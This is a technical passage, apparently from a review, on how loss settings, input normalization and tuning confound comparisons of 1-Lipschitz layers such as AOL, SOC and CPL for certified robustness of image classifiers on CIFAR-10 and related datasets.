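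Optimization is another possible explanation, because a comparison with adversarial training suggests that better functions exist. CAAT, a form of adversarial training that also targets the network's confidence, gave a standard ResNet-18 88.8% clean accuracy and 58.1% under AutoAttack at radius 0.5. The constrained network with L = 128 had almost the same clean accuracy, 88.6%, but only 32.8% under attack. Dividing the CAAT network by its Lipschitz constant would make it 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy or resistance to attack. Unless AutoAttack missed many adversarial examples, the constrained network falls well short of what a 1-Lipschitz function can do. However, nobody knows how to certify the CAAT network's robustness with little computation.

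Part of the gap may also come from poor generalization. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) attributes the gap between the robustness possible in theory and that achieved in practice to training methods that either don't keep the network's slope low near the data or don't generalize well enough. In its experiments, combining robust training with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, improved generalization.

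At L = 128, the constrained network was overconfident by 5.5 points, slightly more than the unconstrained one. This suggests it fitted its training images considerably better than new ones, though only its training accuracy could confirm this. If so, dropout or more data might help at L = 128. Neither is likely to help much at L = 1, where the network was underconfident by 23 points and probably had trouble fitting even its training images.

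## Comparing methods trained with different loss settings

In the sweep by Prach and Lampert, changing only the loss moved one network's clean accuracy by more than 30 points. But papers on 1-Lipschitz layers tend to compare one trained network per method, each with the loss its authors preferred, so a difference between two such networks may come from the layers, the loss settings or both.

### Two methods or two settings

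Prach and Lampert compare their AOL networks with skew-orthogonal convolutions (SOC), which obtain an orthogonal layer by exponentiating a skew-symmetric kernel. The SOC network in the table has 15 layers, and Singla and colleagues trained it with certificate regularization. All figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Offset u | Temperature t | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
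|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL-Small, headline setting | √2 | 1/4 | 69.8% | 62.0% | 54.4% | 47.1% |
| SOC with certificate regularization | 0 | 1 | 76.4% | 63.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% |
| AOL-Small, a quarter of both | √2/4 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% |

At the headline setting, AOL appears more robust but less accurate than SOC. Its clean accuracy is 6.6 points lower, and its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 is 11.6 points higher. With a quarter of the offset and temperature, AOL-Small is one point ahead of SOC in clean accuracy, level with it in certified accuracy at 36/255 and 2.5 points behind at 108/255.

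SOC's results are even closer to an interpolation between the two AOL settings. In the sweep, AOL's clean accuracy falls from 77.4% to 70.4% as the offset rises from √2/4 to √2, and SOC's 76.4% is one seventh of the way down that range. Linearly interpolating AOL's certified accuracies at the same position gives 62.9%, 48.7% and 35.1%, all within half a percentage point of SOC's. Much of the apparent difference between the methods therefore comes from the choice of operating point. Prach and Lampert themselves attribute AOL's lower clean accuracy to training aimed at high robustness.

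The two layers may still not be equally good. AOL-Small cuts the image into patches and passes them through 14 convolutional and 14 fully connected layers, while the SOC network is purely convolutional up to its last layer. Prach and Lampert trained for 1,000 epochs, whereas the usual SOC recipe, which Lai and colleagues follow in their own experiments, takes 200. SOC may therefore have reached the same point with much less training. The comparison also includes only one SOC network, which lies close to AOL's front. With other loss settings, SOC might have a better front.

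On CIFAR-100, AOL-Small again has lower clean accuracy than SOC (42.4% against 47.8%) but higher certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 (19.2% against 15.8%). Prach and Lampert report no sweep on that dataset, so it is unclear whether a smaller offset would close the gap there too.

### The settings in the main papers

Besides AOL, the main layers include the orthogonal convolutions BCOP (Li and colleagues), SOC, Cayley, LOT and BRO (Lai and colleagues). CPL, from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), and SLL, from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), subtract a limited correction from the layer's input, which gives each layer a built-in shortcut.

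The table lists the loss settings used with these layers. A dash marks an unconfirmed setting, which the paper may still include.

| Layer or network | Loss | t | u | Added term | Input scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP (2019), SOC (2021), SLL (2023) | — | — | — | — | — |
| Cayley (2021) | Hinge | None | — | — | — |
| SOC with regularizer (2021) | Cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | γ = 0.5 or 0.1 | — |
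| CPL (2021) | Cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | None | Normalized, factor — |
| AOL (2022) | Cross-entropy | 1/4 | √2 | None | 0 to 1 |
| LOT (2022) | Cross-entropy | — | — | Certificate regularization, γ — | — |
| N-Activations (2023) | Cross-entropy | 1/4 | About 0.4 | — | — |
| Seven layers compared (2024) | Cross-entropy | 1/4 | 0.40 | None | Channel means subtracted |
| LiResNet (2024) | Cross-entropy with EMMA | — | Set per rival class | — | — |
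| BRONet (2025) | Annealed, with EMMA | 0.75 | 2, plus EMMA | β = 5 | — |
| LipConvNet with BRO (2025) | Annealed | 0.75 | 2√2 | β = 5 | — |
| LiST (2026) | Cross-entropy | Replaced by L | 0 or 3, on logits scaled by L | None | Not stated |

The hinge entry for Cayley comes from Brau and colleagues, and the entry for LOT comes from Lai and colleagues. The LiResNet row refers to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024).

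Any two methods in the table may differ in loss settings or input scale. Results within a single paper can also come from different losses. The CPL paper retrained SOC with its own cross-entropy loss, optimizer and normalized inputs, but copied the results for SOC with certificate regularization from Singla and colleagues, whose code was not yet public.

### Holding the loss fixed

Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, ran the most systematic test. They put seven layers into the same convolutional architecture and trained them with the same optimizer and loss, at four network sizes and on four datasets. The loss had a temperature of 1/4 and an offset of 2√2 · 36/255, or about 0.40, which is twice the margin that the test radius requires, to leave some reserve for generalization. Each network trained for a fixed time on one graphics card, so faster layers got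 more epochs.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for every combination of layer, size and dataset. This took 16 two-hour runs per combination (12 on the dataset with the largest images), according to the technical appendix. The paper kept the values that gave the highest certified accuracy at 36/255 on held-out images.

The table shows CIFAR-10 results after 24 hours for each layer, at the size where its certified accuracy was highest. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

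| Layer | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Share of correct predictions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9% | 66.3% | 86% |
| CPL | 76.8% | 65.2% | 85% |
| LOT | 76.6% | 64.6% | 84% |
| SLL | 75.3% | 62.8% | 83% |
| AOL | 73.7% | 61.5% | 83% |
| BCOP | 74.6% | 61.5% | 82% |
| Cayley | 74.2% | 61.1% | 82% |

With the same loss, SOC beats AOL by 3.2 points in clean accuracy and 4.8 points in certified accuracy, so AOL's apparent advantage in robustness disappears, at least at this radius. The layers rank in nearly the same order in both columns, so a better layer mostly improves both accuracies.

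The share of correct predictions certified at 36/255 varies only between 82% and 86% across seven types of 1-Lipschitz layer. In Prach and Lampert's sweep, changing the loss settings within one architecture moved this share from 57% to 94%. When two published networks differ greatly in this share, their loss settings are a likely cause.

The ranking of the methods depends on the dataset and the training time. SOC also led on CIFAR-100, but LOT led on Tiny-ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. After two hours of training on CIFAR-10, the largest AOL network certified 51.4% of the test images and the largest SOC network 46.2%. After 24 hours, the AOL network certified 61.5% and the SOC network 65.4%.

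Prach and colleagues think the deciding factor is how easily a layer can represent the identity map. SOC, CPL and SLL can act as shortcuts, AOL and LOT start training close to the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. This explanation fits the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ranking better than the top, where LOT ranks above SLL.

Training every layer with the same loss settings may still favor some layers over others. If a network uses only half of its permitted slope, its logits are half as large, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. The shared temperature might then suit one layer but leave another short of its best trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Prach and colleagues also report certified accuracy only at 36/255, so we can't tell from their results which layer is best at larger radii.

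Lai and colleagues later compared seven types of layer in LiResNet at three radii, training every network with the annealed loss and extra images from a generative model. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.2% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 52.2% to 54.5%. LOT had the lowest certified accuracy at 108/255, but it needed so much memory that its network had two LOT layers instead of the usual twelve. The Cayley network had only six Cayley layers, but came within 0.2 points of the best result at that radius.

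Two of the seven layers, SLL and SOC, repeat the earlier case. In the published results that Lai and colleagues collected, a large SLL network has 73.3% clean accuracy and 47.1% certified accuracy at radius 108/255, while a 20-layer SOC network has 76.3% and 36.0%. SLL again looks more robust and less accurate. But in LiResNet, SOC was ahead of SLL by 0.8 to 1.4 points in clean accuracy and in certified accuracy at every radius. The layer alone therefore can't explain the published difference. The loss may explain it, but the architectures and training data also differed.

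The order changed again in the third comparison, which used LipConvNet. With the annealed loss and an initial width of 32 channels, LOT beat SOC on CIFAR-100 by 1.6 points in clean accuracy and 0.8 points at 36/255. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the layers, because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget, architecture and target radius.

### What a sound comparison reports

Two networks can't be ranked at a single radius if their certified accuracies cross as the radius grows. At 36/255, the SOC network with certificate regularization is one point ahead of AOL-Small at its headline setting, but at 72/255 it is almost six points behind. A comparison should report clean accuracy and certified accuracy at several radii, including one large enough to show the gain from a high offset or temperature.

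A comparison should also trace a Pareto front for each method by varying the loss settings. A network that scores better on every measure may do so only because it was trained with a better loss, as with Chiron and colleagues' ResNet-18 with L = 4 compared with the one with L = 1. To show that one layer is better than another, the comparison must find, for every point on the other layer's front, a setting at which the first layer matches or beats it.

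Methods tuned with equal effort can end up with different hyperparameters. *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* uses learning rates of about 0.025 for AOL, 0.1 for SOC and 0.4 for CPL. For Prach and colleagues' medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10, the best rates ranged from 0.006 for BCOP to 0.09 for SLL. A shared learning rate would have put some of these layers at a disadvantage. The same argument applies to the temperature and offset, which Prach and colleagues did not tune separately for each layer.

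Tuning every layer at every loss setting would take a lot of computing time. In their experiments, each combination of layer and size took 32 hours of search and a further 24 hours for the longest run. Repeating this at five loss settings for seven layers would take almost 2,000 hours on one graphics card, for a single size and dataset. Comparing only the two or three leading layers this way would be more realistic.

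Input normalization needs reporting because it can imitate the whole contrast between the two AOL settings. Dividing the pixel values by 0.25 makes the network a function 4h of the original image, where h is 1-Lipschitz, so the scores inside the softmax become

(4h − u·y) / t = (h − (u/4)·y) / (t/4)

This is equivalent to dividing both the offset and the temperature by four. Two laboratories could therefore use the same layer and the same values of t and u and still report results as far apart as those of the two AOL-Small networks, even if both correctly converted their certified radii back to the original pixel scale.

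Repeated runs matter when the differences between methods are small. Prach and Lampert's two results for AOL-Small at the headline setting differ by 0.4 to 0.8 points, which is about the size of many of the gaps between layers. Copied figures also need checking. For what appears to be the same SLL network, the technical appendix lists 51.3% certified accuracy at 108/255, while Lai and colleagues list 47.1%.

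Anyone comparing the methods must also verify that every network is 1-Lipschitz. Prach and colleagues left out ECO, another orthogonal convolution, because the published code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers in their architecture. They noticed this partly from the spread of the activations within a batch, which a 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase.

### When one radius is enough

An application may fix the radius in advance, for example through a specification that limits how far an input can be disturbed. Certifying beyond that radius does not help the user, so it is legitimate to tune every setting for the required radius. Prach and colleagues chose both the offset and the training hyperparameters to maximize certified accuracy at 36/255. Each method's best tuned result at the required radius is more useful to this user than a whole front.

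This defence requires that every method is trained for the same radius. The headline comparison between AOL and SOC doesn't meet that condition, because Prach and Lampert chose an offset for AOL that corresponds to a radius of 1. If the required radius is 36/255, it is fairer to use the AOL result from the smaller offset, which puts AOL-Small level with SOC at 63.0%.

Clean accuracy still matters at a fixed radius, because most inputs may be unperturbed. The AOL-Small networks with u = √2/4 and u = √2 have nearly the same certified accuracy at 36/255, so a user who looked only at that number might pick the second, whose clean accuracy is seven points lower.

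Researchers usually choose the radius by convention rather than to meet a requirement. Prach and colleagues kept 36/255 for Imagenette for consistency, although they call such perturbations tiny at that image size. Spread evenly over a 256 × 256 colour image, this perturbation changes each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.
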